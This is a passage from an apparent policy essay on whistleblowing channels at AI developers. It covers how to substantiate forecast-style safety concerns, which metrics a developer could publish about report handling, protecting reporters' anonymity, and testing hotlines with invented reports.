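The same practical failures can probably happen at AI developers too. Web forms can break, directors can distrust anonymous reports, and executives can launch despite a clear warning.

Substantiation is harder to apply. An investigator can find out whether anyone ran the biological test that the engineer says is missing. If the engineer instead reports that the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous model, there may be no record that could prove her right. Her concern is a forecast, and if the company responds by making the test harder or delaying the launch, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. The Boeing pilot's judgement was also a forecast, and it took two crashes to confirm how serious the danger was.

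A developer that judged its channel by the share of reports substantiated would give compliance staff a reason to favour reports that are easy to confirm, such as a stolen laptop, over doubts about a model. It would do better to split a safety concern into its factual claims, which someone can check, and its judgement about risk, which technical reviewers can accept or reject with written reasons. Some concerns could also include a dated prediction, such as that outside testers will get around a safeguard within three months of launch. After a few dozen such predictions, the company would have some idea whether its reviewers were dismissing too many accurate ones.

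Fines and lawsuits are also poor measures for the gravest AI risks, because the goal is to prevent the harm from ever happening. If a good channel halved a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the channel worked. Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so they give quicker feedback, but only if staff report them.

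### What a developer could publish

A developer can publish figures about the handling of reports without revealing what anyone reported:

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Safety concerns and near-misses, counted separately, per 100 people who can use the channel | A low number may mean that people are afraid or don't know about the channel |
| Time to reply | Median days until a person replies, and until the company decides what to do | Staff may close difficult cases too quickly |
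| Share escalated | Reports that reached a director or someone else outside the management chain concerned | A manager may have fixed the problem without needing to escalate it |
| Share leading to a change | Reports after which the company changed a test, a safeguard, a rule or a launch | A corrected typo could count as a change |
| Retaliation complaints | Complaints received and upheld | People who have already been punished may not complain again |

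These measures are more informative when read together. If reports rise while reply times and the share of reports that lead to a change hold steady, staff probably trust the channel more. If reports rise and changes become rare, the company may be collecting concerns without dealing with them. If a company set a target for any one measure, its staff would be tempted to improve that number without improving the channel.

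Small counts could still expose someone who made a report. At NAVEX's median rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year. If 5% concerned model safety, there would be about four safety reports. If the company stated that one safety report reached the board between July and September, an engineer's manager could infer that she had bypassed him. The company could publish once a year, write "fewer than five" for small numbers and combine several years before giving percentages. Several developers could also publish joint figures, but readers then couldn't tell which developers had good channels.

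Test reports avoid the problem because they involve no real reporter. A developer could hire an outsider to do what Soltes did and send made-up concerns through its hotline. It could then publish how many arrived, whether they reached someone who understood them, and how long the replies took. The testers would have to warn a senior person in advance, so that nobody suspended a model because of an invented danger.

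No AI developer in AIWI's comparison had published figures on how its channel performs, though some may have done so since. Kyle Welch, who co-wrote the hotline study, told Financial Advisor that investors typically can't get data on internal reports from other companies either. He would like companies to make them public but doesn't know if that will ever happen.

Large developers should already have much of the information, because they need it for SB 53's quarterly reports to directors. Time to reply would be a sensible figure to publish first, because it reveals almost nothing about the reports themselves and would help an engineer with an urgent concern decide how long to wait before raising it elsewhere.
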